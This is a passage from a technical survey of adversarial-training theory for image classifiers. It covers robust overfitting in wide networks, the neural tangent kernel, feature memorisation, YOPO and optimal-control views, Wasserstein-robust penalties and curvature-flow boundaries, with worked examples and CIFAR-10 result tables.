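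The rest comes from the noise itself, as the case ε = 1 shows. In that case q is 1 at the robust optimum, so κ has the correct value, 1, at every learning rate η for which training converges. The average of θ is exactly the robust solution, θ₀/2. The noise around that average is tiny in any one direction, but its total length does not shrink as d grows, and it raises the robust risk from 0.90 to 0.90/(1 − η/2). At η = 0.5 the risk is 1.20. At any learning rate above about 0.2, the trained model does worse under attack than a model that ignores its input.

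## Wide neural networks: how robustness is gained and lost during training

A linear model keeps the same input features throughout training, but a neural network learns new ones, so the network's training equations rarely have explicit solutions. Very wide networks are an exception because their features hardly change.

During adversarial training, a network's accuracy on attacked test images often peaks partway through and then falls, even though its accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Rice and colleagues described this problem, called robust overfitting, in 2020, and researchers have used wide networks to study it. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, solved the equations for adversarial training of a wide network and concluded that the effect of including attacks gradually disappears over long training.

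### Why a wide network is nearly linear in its parameters

Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

f(θ, x) = (1/√m) Σ cⱼσ(wⱼ·x),

where every cⱼ is 1 or −1, σ is a smooth activation function and θ collects the weights wⱼ. If every wⱼ moves by about 1/√m, each neuron changes the output by about 1/m, and the m changes can add up to a change of order one. The second-order effect of such a move is about m^(−3/2) per neuron, or 1/√m in total, which vanishes as m grows. The network can therefore fit its data while staying so close to its initial parameters θ₀ that

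f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇_θ f(θ₀, x)·(θ − θ₀).

This approximation is linear in θ but not in x. The neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(θ₀, x)·∇_θ f(θ₀, x′),

measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. Let r be the vector of errors on the training examples, and let K without arguments be the matrix of kernel values between those examples. Under squared loss, ordinary gradient flow gives

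dr/dt = −Kr, so r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0).

The errors determine the output at every other input x, because f(x) changes by K(x, X)K⁻¹(r(t) − r(0)), where K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs.

### The attack as a matrix

Fu and Wang replace the attack budget with an ascent rate. At training time t, the attacker starts from the clean input xᵢ and follows the raw gradient of the loss at rate aᵢ(t) for a fixed search time S, without being confined to an uncertainty set.

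Let Gᵢ be the squared length of the network's input gradient at xᵢ. If that gradient stays fixed during the search, the error grows at the rate aᵢGᵢ times itself, so the attack multiplies it by e^(aᵢGᵢS). The learner then trains on the larger errors:

dr/dt = −K·E(t)·r,

where E(t) is the diagonal matrix of these factors. Fu and Wang give the solution

r(t) = e^(−KΞ(t)) r(0), Ξ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ E(τ) dτ.

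Without an attack, Ξ(t) is t times the identity matrix, so the attack's whole effect enters through Ξ(t).

The formula is exact if the ascent rates are constant. If they vary, it generally fails, because the proof combines a product of matrix exponentials into a single exponential, which is valid only when the matrices commute. For instance, attacking one example strongly in the first half of training and another in the second half gives the same Ξ as the reverse order, but usually produces a different network.

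With a single training example and an exponent aGS of 0.5, the error is

r(t) = r(0)e^(−1.65Kt),

since e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. The attacked learner passes through exactly the same networks as the ordinary learner, 1.65 times as fast, and reaches the same limit. The same happens with many examples if they all have the same exponent. In this model, an attack can change the path only by speeding up some examples more than others.

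Suppose there are two examples with answers 1 and −1, K is the identity matrix, and all outputs start at zero. A new input has a kernel value of ½ with each example. Ordinary training always predicts 0 there, because the two examples cancel. If the exponent is 0.5 for the first example and 0 for the second, the prediction at the new input is

½(e^(−t) − e^(−1.65t)).

It rises to 0.09 at time 0.77 and then returns to zero.

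### Long training and the ordinary solution

Fu and Wang call this return "AT degeneration" and consider it the main cause of robust overfitting. In their account, the network gains robustness while the matrix e^(−KΞ(t)) differs from its counterpart in ordinary training, and loses it as both matrices go to zero. Early stopping helps because it ends training before the difference disappears.

They assume that the perturbations are small, and suggest that under large ones the network may converge to a different solution. The linearised equations do not allow this exception. Take V = rᵀK⁻¹r, with K positive definite. Every attack factor is at least 1, so

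dV/dt = −2rᵀE(t)r ≤ −2‖r‖².

The errors therefore go to zero for an attack of any strength, and the outputs at all other inputs converge to those that ordinary training produces. The same argument holds when the ascent rate varies over time.

Replacing the budget with an ascent rate matters more. The attacker's speed is proportional to the error, so once the network fits an example, the attack no longer moves it. An attacker with a fixed budget would still move the input by ε. Even so, restoring a fixed-size attack would not change the limit as long as the input gradients stay frozen. If the attack always adds bᵢ to the size of error i, the equation becomes

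dr/dt = −K(r + b·sign(r)),

taken entry by entry, and the errors still reach zero.

The result follows from freezing the input gradients, which measure how sensitive the model is to its input. In linear regression, training against a strong attack reduces this sensitivity even though the error increases. Fu and Wang fix the sensitivity at its initial value, so a worse fit cannot reduce it. They also compute the parameter gradient at the clean input rather than the attacked one.

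Their approximation theorem justifies this by letting the number of input features d grow with the layer widths. Input length then grows as √d, while the attack moves each input by only a bounded distance, so its effect per pixel shrinks to zero. By contrast, a maximum-norm budget of ε allows a move of length up to ε√d, which grows as fast as the input.

### The test on CIFAR-10

To test the theory, Fu and Wang used the matrix Ξ to design Adv-NTK, a training method for infinitely wide networks. It builds the network's formula from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, then attacks another 2,000 images with PGD and adjusts the diagonal entries of Ξ to lower the squared error on the attacked images.

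They compared it with ordinary adversarial training of finite networks for 20,000 steps, and with infinitely wide networks trained without an attack (NTK in the table). Both comparisons used all 12,000 images. The table gives the percentage accuracy on test images under a ten-step PGD attack. MLPs are fully connected networks, CNNs are convolutional networks, and the number in each name is the network's depth.

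| Network | Adversarial training, 4/255 | NTK, 4/255 | Adv-NTK, 4/255 | Adversarial training, 8/255 | NTK, 8/255 | Adv-NTK, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 3 | 30.64 | 9.93 | 27.35 | 26.93 | 2.81 | 23.45 |
| MLP, 5 | 28.70 | 16.24 | 29.04 | 21.05 | 4.74 | 21.90 |
| MLP, 10 | 10.00 | 24.43 | 30.91 | 10.00 | 10.04 | 20.21 |
| CNN, 3 | 18.29 | 5.01 | 29.31 | 12.62 | 1.31 | 26.79 |
| CNN, 5 | 20.10 | 7.99 | 30.46 | 11.12 | 1.65 | 23.48 |
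| CNN, 10 | 10.00 | 16.02 | 26.61 | 10.00 | 3.50 | 13.13 |

Ordinary adversarial training did best on the shallow MLPs. On the deepest networks it collapsed to 10%, which is chance accuracy for ten classes, so Adv-NTK's large wins there come from adversarial training failing to train the networks at all. On photographs of house numbers, adversarial training of the three-layer CNN reached 57.07% at the smaller budget, against 22.83% for Adv-NTK. All the MLPs collapsed on that data set.

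The comparison also favours Adv-NTK because Adv-NTK uses a validation set, while adversarial training runs to the end without early stopping. Fu and Wang acknowledge that Adv-NTK could not beat the best network reached during adversarial training.

Adv-NTK clearly improves on the unattacked infinite network, so some choices of Ξ produce robustness. But the method searches for such a matrix directly instead of following the training equations. It also adjusts a separate number for each image and class, 100,000 in all, whereas in the theory all ten classes of an image share one number. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adversarial training finds these matrices, or that the network later loses robustness by converging to the ordinary solution.

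### Evidence from networks of ordinary width

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which the robust error on the training data keeps falling while performance on test data worsens. A network that converged to the ordinary solution should instead become vulnerable on its training images too. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting is more severe at larger perturbation budgets, up to 8/255, and fairly mild at 2/255.

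The timing of robust overfitting also doesn't fit gradient flow well. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports that test robustness starts to fall shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate. In a gradient flow, a lower rate only slows progress along the same path, so it should delay the decline. The large steps may have been limiting the overfitting, an effect that gradient flow leaves out. The same paper also finds robust overfitting in Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found that switching to the Muon optimiser speeds up the early gains in robustness but does not prevent some of that robustness from being lost later.

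The kernel also changes during adversarial training, and *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) identifies three stages in its evolution. Feng and Paudice found that the largest curvature of the loss, measured with the attacked inputs held fixed, first rose and then oscillated downwards to well below 2/η, the usual level in ordinary training. Under squared loss, a network with a frozen kernel would have nearly constant curvature.

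### Convergence when the attack keeps its budget

Gao and colleagues also keep the network near its initial parameters, but they allow any attack within the uncertainty set and train on the attacked inputs. Their theorem bounds the surrogate loss, which is the loss under the attack that the program actually runs.

The attack may jump as the parameters change, so the usual proofs of convergence do not apply. Gao and colleagues instead treat the attacker as an opponent who chooses a new loss function at every step:

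1. With the attacked inputs of step t held fixed, the loss is a nearly convex function of the parameters, because the network is nearly linear in them.
2. Gradient descent on a changing sequence of convex losses does almost as well on average as any fixed parameter vector θ* in the region, even if an opponent picks the losses.
3. On any attacked inputs, the loss of θ* is at most its robust loss.

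The surrogate loss therefore comes within a chosen tolerance τ of the lowest robust loss in the region at some step. For a ReLU network with H layers, the proof uses projection to keep the parameters in a region of radius R, and requires a width of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷. With three layers and τ = 0.1, this width is about 4 × 10¹⁴ R⁹, ignoring constant factors.

This bound is useful only if the region contains a robust network. Gao and colleagues prove that one exists for two-layer networks, assuming that some function in the kernel's function space fits all the attacked inputs. The width may have to grow exponentially with the input dimension. The result covers only the training examples and the attack used in training, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

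Gao and colleagues also prove that robust fitting needs more capacity than ordinary fitting. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A network family with VC dimension of order n log n can fit any labels on n separated points, but fitting them robustly requires a VC dimension of at least order nd, where d is the input dimension.

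### Flat at the training points, steep between them

Fitting the training data robustly can make the model more sensitive elsewhere. *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* (Zhang and Li, 2023) shows this for kernel regression, which corresponds to training a very wide network. The learner minimises the average worst-case squared error plus λ‖f‖², where ‖f‖ is the size of the function f as measured by the kernel.

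If f fits an example perfectly, an attack of small Euclidean norm ε raises its squared error to about ε²‖∇f‖². When λ is much smaller than ε², the learner therefore makes f nearly flat at every training point. Because f must still match the target value at each point, it has to change more steeply between them.

With inputs 0, 1 and 2, answers 0, 1 and 2, and the integral of f″² as the penalty, the ordinary solution is a straight line with slope 1. If f must also have zero slope at the three inputs, the solution is a smooth staircase whose slope reaches 1.5 halfway up each step. On the staircase, moving a training input from 0 to 0.1 changes its output by 0.028, and moving a new input from 0.5 to 0.6 changes its output by 0.148. On the line, both changes are 0.1.

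This matches the rise in training robustness and fall in test robustness better than convergence to the ordinary solution does. Zhang and Li prove, in several specific settings, that adversarial training without regularisation has a larger prediction error and a steeper maximum slope than ordinary kernel regression. With a suitable λ, it does better on both measures. When λ is of order ε², the solution lies between the staircase and the ordinary fit. Early stopping may help for the same reason, because in linear regression it acts much like a ridge penalty. However, the theorem describes only the minimiser for very small ε and λ, not the path of training.

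### Learning features and memorising noise

Theorists study how features develop using small networks and artificial images made of patches, some of which carry a signal for the class. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024), each class has a robust feature that is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature that is weak but appears in many.

Early in training, the growth of a feature depends roughly on the sum of its cubed strengths over the input patches, because the activation function is cubic near zero. Suppose the robust feature appears in one patch with strength 5, and the non-robust feature appears in 1,000 patches with strength 1. The sums are 125 and 1,000, so ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature. An attack that can lower every strength by 1 reduces the sums to 64 and 0, and the network then learns the robust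 feature. Li and Li prove a result of this kind for a two-layer convolutional network trained against a one-step attack.

A network can also fit attacked training images without becoming robust on new ones. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2023) construct a classifier that answers correctly throughout a ball around each training image and behaves like an ordinary, non-robust classifier everywhere else. For N training images in D dimensions, it needs only about ND more parameters than the ordinary classifier, whereas a classifier that is robust on new images may need a number exponential in D. They also prove that adversarial training of a two-layer network on patch data passes through three stages and ends in this kind of memorisation.

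Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace memorisation to training images that the network cannot classify robustly. In their model, most examples contain a feature that the network can learn, and a few contain another feature that it cannot represent. The remaining patches are random noise. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The network learns the shared feature, and the gradients from the examples that contain it fade.
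2. The other examples keep large errors, so their gradients persist.
3. The network reduces those errors by memorising the noise patches of individual examples.
4. An attacker can use the memorised directions to overpower the robust feature on new inputs.

The third stage, memorisation, comes later because the shared feature receives gradients from nearly all N examples, while each noise patch receives them from only one. By Lee and Chung's estimates, memorisation takes about N(α/‖ξ‖)³ times as long as learning the feature, up to logarithmic factors, where α is the strength of the feature and ‖ξ‖ is the typical length of a noise patch. The robust test error goes to zero if every example contains the learnable feature. If a few examples lack it, the error ends at 50% or more, even though the network has kept the robust feature.

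In this model, the network cannot represent the second feature by construction, and the training attack alters only the signal patch. Memorisation might be harder if the attack could also alter the noise.

On CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks with six robust training methods and examined each at its most robust epoch. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. For a much larger network the number was 1,559, so the difficulty depends on the network as well as the image. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a training subset with unlearnable ones, robust overfitting worsened as the share rose.

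They also studied distillation, in which a network learns from the predicted probabilities of an already robust teacher instead of from fixed labels. With a teacher that was uncertain about the unlearnable images, robust accuracy ended 0.53 percentage points below its peak, averaged over five distillation methods. With a confident teacher, it fell by 7.23 points. The two teacher networks may differ in other relevant ways, but the result supports the idea that forcing a network to fit images beyond its ability damages its robustness.

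### Ordinary training can miss a robust network

Fu and Wang's account also requires the ordinary solution to be vulnerable. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove a similar vulnerability for two-layer ReLU networks of any width. They use logistic or exponential loss, under which the parameters grow without limit and leave the region where the kernel approximation holds.

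The m training inputs have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. A network can classify them robustly by using a separate neuron for each example, active only near that example. Changing the predicted class of any training input then requires a perturbation of length proportional to √d.

Gradient flow without an attack converges in direction to a different kind of network. If it classifies every example correctly at some point, its limit is a stationary point of the problem

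minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

This gives the largest margin for a linear classifier. In a two-layer network, keeping θ small favours neurons shared by many examples, and the weights of each shared neuron combine many training inputs. A perturbation along Σ yᵢxᵢ only slightly changes the alignment with each training input, but these changes add up in a shared neuron.

Vardi and colleagues prove that a perturbation along this direction, with the appropriate sign, changes the predicted class of every training example. If each class makes up a fixed share of the data, the perturbation's length is at most a constant times √(d/m). With d = 10,000 and m = 3,000 orthogonal inputs, √(d/m) is 1.8, while the robust network withstands perturbations of length 25. The same perturbation works for any network width and initial parameters.

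The theorem requires that there be fewer examples than input dimensions, or at least that few examples lie exactly at the margin. In experiments with much larger data sets, the same kind of perturbation still changed the predicted class of almost all examples.

Ordinary training can produce a robust network with other data and activation functions. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites a proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust shallow networks on clustered data if the activation is a polynomial version of ReLU. The paper's own example is a network with two ReLU neurons, trained on the inputs −1 and 1 with opposite labels. Once the network classifies both inputs correctly, gradient flow and gradient descent with small steps move the decision boundary towards 0, the most robust position.

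For almost every initialisation, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only like 1/ln t under gradient descent. Gradient flow is just as slow, although Smorodinsky and colleagues present the slowness as a weakness of gradient descent that the analysis of the flow hides. Late in training, the sum u of the first neuron's weight and bias obeys du/dt = e^(−u), so it grows like ln t. The second neuron behaves the same way, so the boundary is at about C/ln t, where C depends on how unbalanced the two neurons were at the start. If C = 1, the boundary is at about 0.07 after a million units of time and 0.04 after a trillion.

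## Other uses of continuous time: network depth and attack size

Some work on adversarial training uses differential equations in which the time variable represents network depth or attack size instead of training time. When it represents depth, time runs through the layers of the network from input to output. When it represents attack size, the equation describes how the best classifier changes as the perturbation budget grows.

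### Layers as time steps

Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to its input,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + hF(xₜ, θₜ),

where θₜ holds the weights of layer t and h is a constant. This is a forward Euler step. With more layers and a smaller h, the network approaches the differential equation dx/dt = F(x, θ(t)), known as a neural ODE. The input is the starting state, which the attacker shifts by δ. The weights act as controls, the term in control theory for quantities that steer a system over time. The learner looks for controls that keep the loss at the final state low from every starting state in the uncertainty set.

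Write a general layer as xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ, θₜ), and let the costate pₜ be minus the gradient of the final loss ℓ(x_T) with respect to xₜ. If Jₜ is the matrix of derivatives of fₜ in x, the chain rule gives

pₜ = Jₜᵀpₜ₊₁, starting from p_T = −∇ℓ(x_T).

This backward equation is backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in a network. For a residual network with h going to zero, it becomes dp/dt = −(∂F/∂x)ᵀp. The forward and backward equations are both derivatives of the Hamiltonian,

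Hₜ(x, p, θ) = p·fₜ(x, θ),

since xₜ₊₁ is its gradient in p and pₜ is its gradient in x, both taken at (xₜ, pₜ₊₁, θₜ).

If changing only the weights of layer t moves xₜ₊₁ by Δ, the final loss changes by −pₜ₊₁·Δ to first order, so the loss falls when the Hamiltonian rises. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem of control theory, the optimal weights maximise the Hamiltonian at every time, with the states and costates held at their optimal values. In continuous time this condition applies even to large changes in the weights, because a large change that lasts a very short time moves the state only slightly. A single layer of a finite network can move the state a long way, so *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the outputs a layer can produce by varying its weights form a convex set.

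In their version for adversarial training, the learner's condition holds at every layer, with the Hamiltonian summed over the examples. The attacker's condition applies only at the first layer, where the best perturbation δ minimises p₁·f₀(x + δ, θ₀).

As stated, this theorem fails when two perturbations are equally harmful. In the one-point example of the section on saddle-point dynamics, the robust solution is θ = 1, where the inputs 0.5 and 1.5 do equal damage. If the model is treated as a one-layer network, the costate at the input 0.5 is 1 and the Hamiltonian is 0.5θ. At the input 1.5, the Hamiltonian is −1.5θ. If θ can range from 0 to 2, the first Hamiltonian is largest at θ = 2 and the second at θ = 0, so neither has its maximum at θ = 1. The proof holds the attack fixed while the learner varies the weights, but when two attacks tie, no single attack makes θ = 1 the learner's best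 choice.

### YOPO: attacking mostly through the first layer

The gradient of the loss with respect to δ is −(∂f₀/∂x)ᵀp₁, so the later layers affect the attack only through the costate p₁. You Only Propagate Once (YOPO; Zhang et al., NeurIPS 2019) saves computation by reusing p₁.

1. Run a full forward and backward pass at the current altered inputs to compute p₁.
2. Hold p₁ fixed and take n attack steps, differentiating only the first layer.
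3. Do lines 1 and 2 a total of m times, continuing from the latest perturbation.
4. Add up the parameter gradients at the m perturbations that end the rounds, and update the weights once.

The attack takes mn steps but needs only about m full passes, whereas PGD needs a full pass for every step. YOPO also trains on the intermediate perturbations, which PGD training discards.

If the first layer is linear, the gradient with p₁ held fixed is the same at every δ. The n steps of a round then amount to one step n times as long. The attack therefore misses any change of direction within the round, as FGSM did in the earlier example of a path that turned halfway. Recomputing p₁ between rounds limits this error.

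The table shows the 2019 results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. YOPO-5-3 means five rounds of three steps.

| Training method | Clean images | 20-step PGD | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.03% | 0.00% | 233 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 90.07% | 39.18% | 1,134 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
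| Free-8 | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 matched ten-step PGD training in less than a fifth of the time, but Zhang and colleagues trained with YOPO for 40 epochs and with PGD for 105. Each epoch took about 12 minutes with YOPO-5-3 and about 26 with PGD, so reusing the costate roughly halved the time per epoch, and the shorter schedule accounts for the rest of the speedup. Training on the intermediate perturbations may be why 40 epochs were enough, but the table has no 40-epoch PGD run to compare with. Free-8, which is nearly the same as YOPO with eight rounds of one step, came close to YOPO-5-3 in both accuracy and time.

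On handwritten digits, YOPO reached 96.27% accuracy against a 40-step attack, compared with 96.56% for 40-step PGD training. It got to that level within 250 seconds, while PGD training took more than 1,250. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, using YOPO's attack in TRADES cut training time from 633 to 259 minutes and raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 44.50% to 46.13%.

The maximum principle inspired YOPO, but the principle's equations for states and costates describe one pass through the network with the weights held fixed. Zhang and colleagues also show that gradient ascent on the Hamiltonian is the same as ordinary gradient descent on the loss. So the control view adds no new equation for how the weights change during training, though it does give conditions that an optimum must satisfy and a way to approximate the attack with less computation.

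### How much a frozen costate costs

Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, proved a convergence bound for a variant of YOPO that trains on one perturbation per example. Within a round, the perturbation moves away from the point at which the program computed p₁. The true costate changes at most in proportion to that distance, so the frozen one is wrong by at most a constant times the attack's step size times n − 1. The attacker then climbs with slightly wrong gradients and hands the learner a slightly wrong perturbation. Over N training steps, the average squared length of the robust risk's gradient is at most

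C₁/√N + C₂(1 − μ/L)^(mn+1) + C₃(n − 1)².

Here the loss must be concave in δ, μ is its least curvature in δ, and L limits how fast the input gradient changes. The first term comes from the mini-batches and shrinks as training continues. The second is the error from stopping the attack early and the third is the error from freezing the costate; longer training removes neither. More rounds always lower the bound, while more steps per round lower it at first and then raise it.

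Seidman and colleagues saw the same pattern on handwritten digits. With m fixed at 5 or 10, accuracy under attack after ten epochs dropped quickly once n passed a certain value. The bound can't predict that value for a deep network, because in the proof C₃ can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

The theorem makes three demanding assumptions:

- The layers must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows sigmoid, tanh and ELU activations.
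- The loss must be strongly concave in the perturbation. No linear model with a convex loss satisfies this, as the section on saddle-point dynamics showed. Seidman and colleagues appeal to distributionally robust optimisation to justify it, but there a penalty on distance can supply the concavity, and their algorithm has no such penalty.
- The learner must train on whichever of the mn perturbations has the smallest true input gradient. Finding it would take the full passes that YOPO avoids.

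Unlike the maximum principle, this result concerns training time. It guarantees that the robust risk's gradient becomes small on average, up to the two attack errors, but it does not establish which stationary point training approaches or the path it takes.

### Weights for tied perturbations

*A minimax optimal control approach for robust neural ODEs* (Cipriani, Scagliotti and Wöhrer, 2023) gives a maximum principle that allows several perturbations to tie for the largest loss. The setting has M examples, each with N possible perturbations. Let gᵢⱼ be the loss on example i at the final time T if the attacker uses perturbation j. The learner minimises the average over i of the largest gᵢⱼ over j.

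At a local minimum, every perturbation has a weight γᵢⱼ ≥ 0. The weights for each example sum to 1, and only perturbations that attain the maximum can have positive weight. Each costate starts from

pᵢⱼ(T) = −(γᵢⱼ/M)∇gᵢⱼ

and follows the backward equation. At almost every time, the optimal control maximises the sum of pᵢⱼ·F(xᵢⱼ, θ) over all examples and perturbations. In the one-point example the same construction gives the inputs 0.5 and 1.5 the weights ¾ and ¼. Their parameter gradients, −0.5 and 1.5, then cancel at θ = 1. These are also the probabilities that the randomised attacker used.

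The theorem assumes that F is continuous and has two continuous derivatives in the state, with a Lipschitz constant that grows at most linearly in the control. The controls must lie in a compact set, and each loss must be convex in the final state, continuously differentiable and bounded below. The theorem does not require the loss to be concave in the perturbation. Like Pontryagin's original principle, it gives conditions that are necessary for a minimum but may also hold at other points.

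A solution of the robust problem therefore satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising a weighted average loss, which is a smooth problem. The correct weights are unknown until the problem is solved, so Cipriani and colleagues recompute approximate weights at every iteration, proportional to exp(c·gᵢⱼ). With c = 0 all perturbations count equally, and as c grows the weight concentrates on the worst one. In the one-point example, applying this rule to the two end inputs gives θ = 0.8 for c = 0, 0.95 for c = 10 and 0.995 for c = 100.

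The method was tested on 200 points in a square, split into two classes by a curved boundary with an empty strip around it. The network had 20 layers, and each point had four perturbations of length 0.02. In the table, margin accuracy is accuracy inside the strip, and confident mistakes are the share of all errors made with more than 70% confidence.

| Training | Test accuracy | Margin accuracy | Confident mistakes |
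|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 94.12% | 56.52% | 78.50% |
| Equal weights | 94.26% | 56.80% | 72.57% |
| Exponential weights, c = 100 | 94.12% | 57.14% | 65.13% |
| Worst perturbation only | 94.68% | 58.31% | 55.76% |

Training on the worst perturbation alone did best on every measure and reached the lowest worst-case loss. But its loss oscillated strongly, because reducing the loss on one perturbation often made another the worst. Exponential weights made training steadier but somewhat less robust. Cipriani and colleagues conclude that these weights are more accurate than equal ones, which is true for margin accuracy but not for test accuracy. The accuracy differences are small, and the experiment has only two input dimensions, where four perturbations can surround a point. In an image with thousands of pixels, a short list of perturbations covers almost none of the uncertainty set.

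### Penalising the costate

The costate at the input is minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so it measures how sensitive the network is to an attack. *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2021; published in *Research in the Mathematical Sciences*, 2022) uses this costate to turn distributionally robust training into a control problem with a penalty.

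Suppose the attacker may choose any data distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of order s, which means that the average of ‖x − x̃‖^s over the moves from x to x̃ is at most ε^s. For s ≥ 2, they prove that the worst-case loss is

E[ℓ] + ε(E‖∇ₓℓ‖*^q)^(1/q) + O(ε²), with 1/s + 1/q = 1.

If the second derivatives of the loss in x have a common bound, the same error bound holds for all parameters. A minimiser of the penalised loss therefore has a worst-case loss within order ε² of the lowest possible, although its parameters may be far from those that minimise the worst-case loss. If s is infinite, each input has its own limit, q is 1, and the penalty is the average gradient norm from the section on regularisation. If s = 2, the penalty is the root mean square of the gradient norms, which is never smaller than the average because the examples share a limit and the attacker can perturb the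 most sensitive ones more. In the two-point example at θ = 0.2, the average is 0.20 and the root mean square is 0.23.

Training with this penalty requires differentiating a gradient. In the control formulation, the state consists of x and its costate p, and each needs its own costate. A training step therefore runs forwards for x, backwards for p, and then forwards and backwards again for the two new variables. The work grows by a constant factor independent of the input dimension, and the program never constructs an attacked image. For infinite s, the algorithm is double backpropagation, which Drucker and Le Cun introduced in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data. For finite s, the penalty depends on an average over the whole data set, so García Trillos and García Trillos advise against small mini-batches.

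Two second-order penalties have also been proposed. If the input gradient is large compared with ε, the extra term is ε²/2 times the curvature of the loss along the gradient. If the gradient is much smaller than ε, the first-order term drops out and the penalty is ε²/2 times the largest positive curvature in any direction. When the two are of similar size, no usable formula exists. The small-gradient case covers models that fit their data perfectly. For a linear model with squared loss and Euclidean attacks, it restores the term ε²‖θ‖² that the first-order penalty omits.

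In a test on handwritten digits with ε = 0.2, the first-order penalty raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 0.68% to 2.09% with the Euclidean norm, and from 0.70% to 23.11% with the maximum norm. Training took about 14% longer. The second-order version took about 39% longer and gave nearly the same accuracy, 2.11% and 22.94%. These gains are much smaller than those in the later experiment, in which mixtures of networks were trained on altered images.

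### The perturbation budget as time

In the two-point example, the robust solution falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as the budget grows from 0 to 0.5. During training at a fixed budget of 0.5, θ rises from 0 to 0.2, so the two curves reach the same parameter from opposite sides.

In *Adversarial Classification*, García Trillos and Murray (2020) study the first kind of curve for two-class classifiers. A classifier can predict class 1 on any region A, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by the class's share of the data, and let ρ = ρ₁ + ρ₀. Without an attacker, the best choice is the Bayes classifier, which predicts class 1 wherever ρ₁ exceeds ρ₀.

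Suppose inputs have one dimension and A is an interval with right end b. An attacker with budget ε causes errors on class-0 inputs up to b + ε and on class-1 inputs from b − ε onwards. Moving b slightly to the right adds errors at the rate ρ₀(b + ε) and removes them at the rate ρ₁(b − ε). At the optimum the two rates are equal:

ρ₀(b + ε) = ρ₁(b − ε).

Differentiating with respect to ε gives a differential equation for b:

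db/dε = −[ρ₀′(b + ε) + ρ₁′(b − ε)] / [ρ₀′(b + ε) − ρ₁′(b − ε)].

At ε = 0 the numerator is the slope of ρ, so the boundary initially moves towards regions with less data, where the attacker can push fewer inputs across it. In one of the paper's examples, the classes are equally common, class 1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class 0 has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier predicts class 1 between −2.57 and 1.24. At a budget of 0.1, the equations give a wider interval, from −2.83 to 1.31.

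García Trillos and Murray prove that in one dimension, under mild conditions, the solution of these equations is the global optimum, not just a local one, for all budgets up to some positive ε₀. The proof pairs inputs of opposite classes that lie within 2ε of each other. The attacker can move both to their midpoint, so every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. This gives a lower bound on the robust risk, which the classifier from the differential equations attains. The equations cannot follow the optimum past a budget at which an interval appears, vanishes or merges with another.

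### Shrinking a circular boundary

In more dimensions the boundary is a curve or surface, and its length or area also affects the robust risk. A Euclidean attack creates new errors only within ε of the boundary, on class-1 inputs inside A and class-0 inputs outside it. For small ε and a smooth boundary, these inputs make up a share of the data equal to about ε times the integral of ρ along the boundary. The robust risk is therefore approximately the ordinary risk plus ε times the boundary's length or area, weighted by data density.

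This penalty pulls the boundary inwards where it bulges. Let κ be the boundary's curvature, which is 1/r for a circle of radius r, and let ∂/∂n be the rate of change in the direction pointing out of A. As ε grows from zero, the boundary of the Bayes classifier starts to move inwards at the speed

(ρκ + ∂ρ/∂n) / |∂(ρ₁ − ρ₀)/∂n|.

The term with κ gives a weighted form of mean curvature flow, in which each point of a boundary moves inwards at a speed equal to the curvature there. That flow reduces the boundary's length as steeply as possible. A circle stays a circle, and its radius obeys dr/dt = −1/r, so

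r(t) = √(r₀² − 2t).

A circle of radius 1 shrinks slowly at first, then faster and faster, and vanishes at time ½.

In an example that allows comparison with an actual robust classifier, the data are spread evenly over a disc of radius 2, and an input at distance u from the centre has class 1 with probability 1 − u/2. The Bayes boundary is the circle of radius 1, and the speed formula gives 1, the same as curvature flow. For a disc-shaped classifier of radius r, setting the derivative of the robust risk to zero gives r² + ε² = r − ε. The table compares the larger solution with the two approximations.

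| Budget ε | Robust disc | Disc under the length penalty | Curvature flow at time ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.944 | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| 0.10 | 0.874 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| 0.17 | 0.726 | 0.783 | 0.812 |

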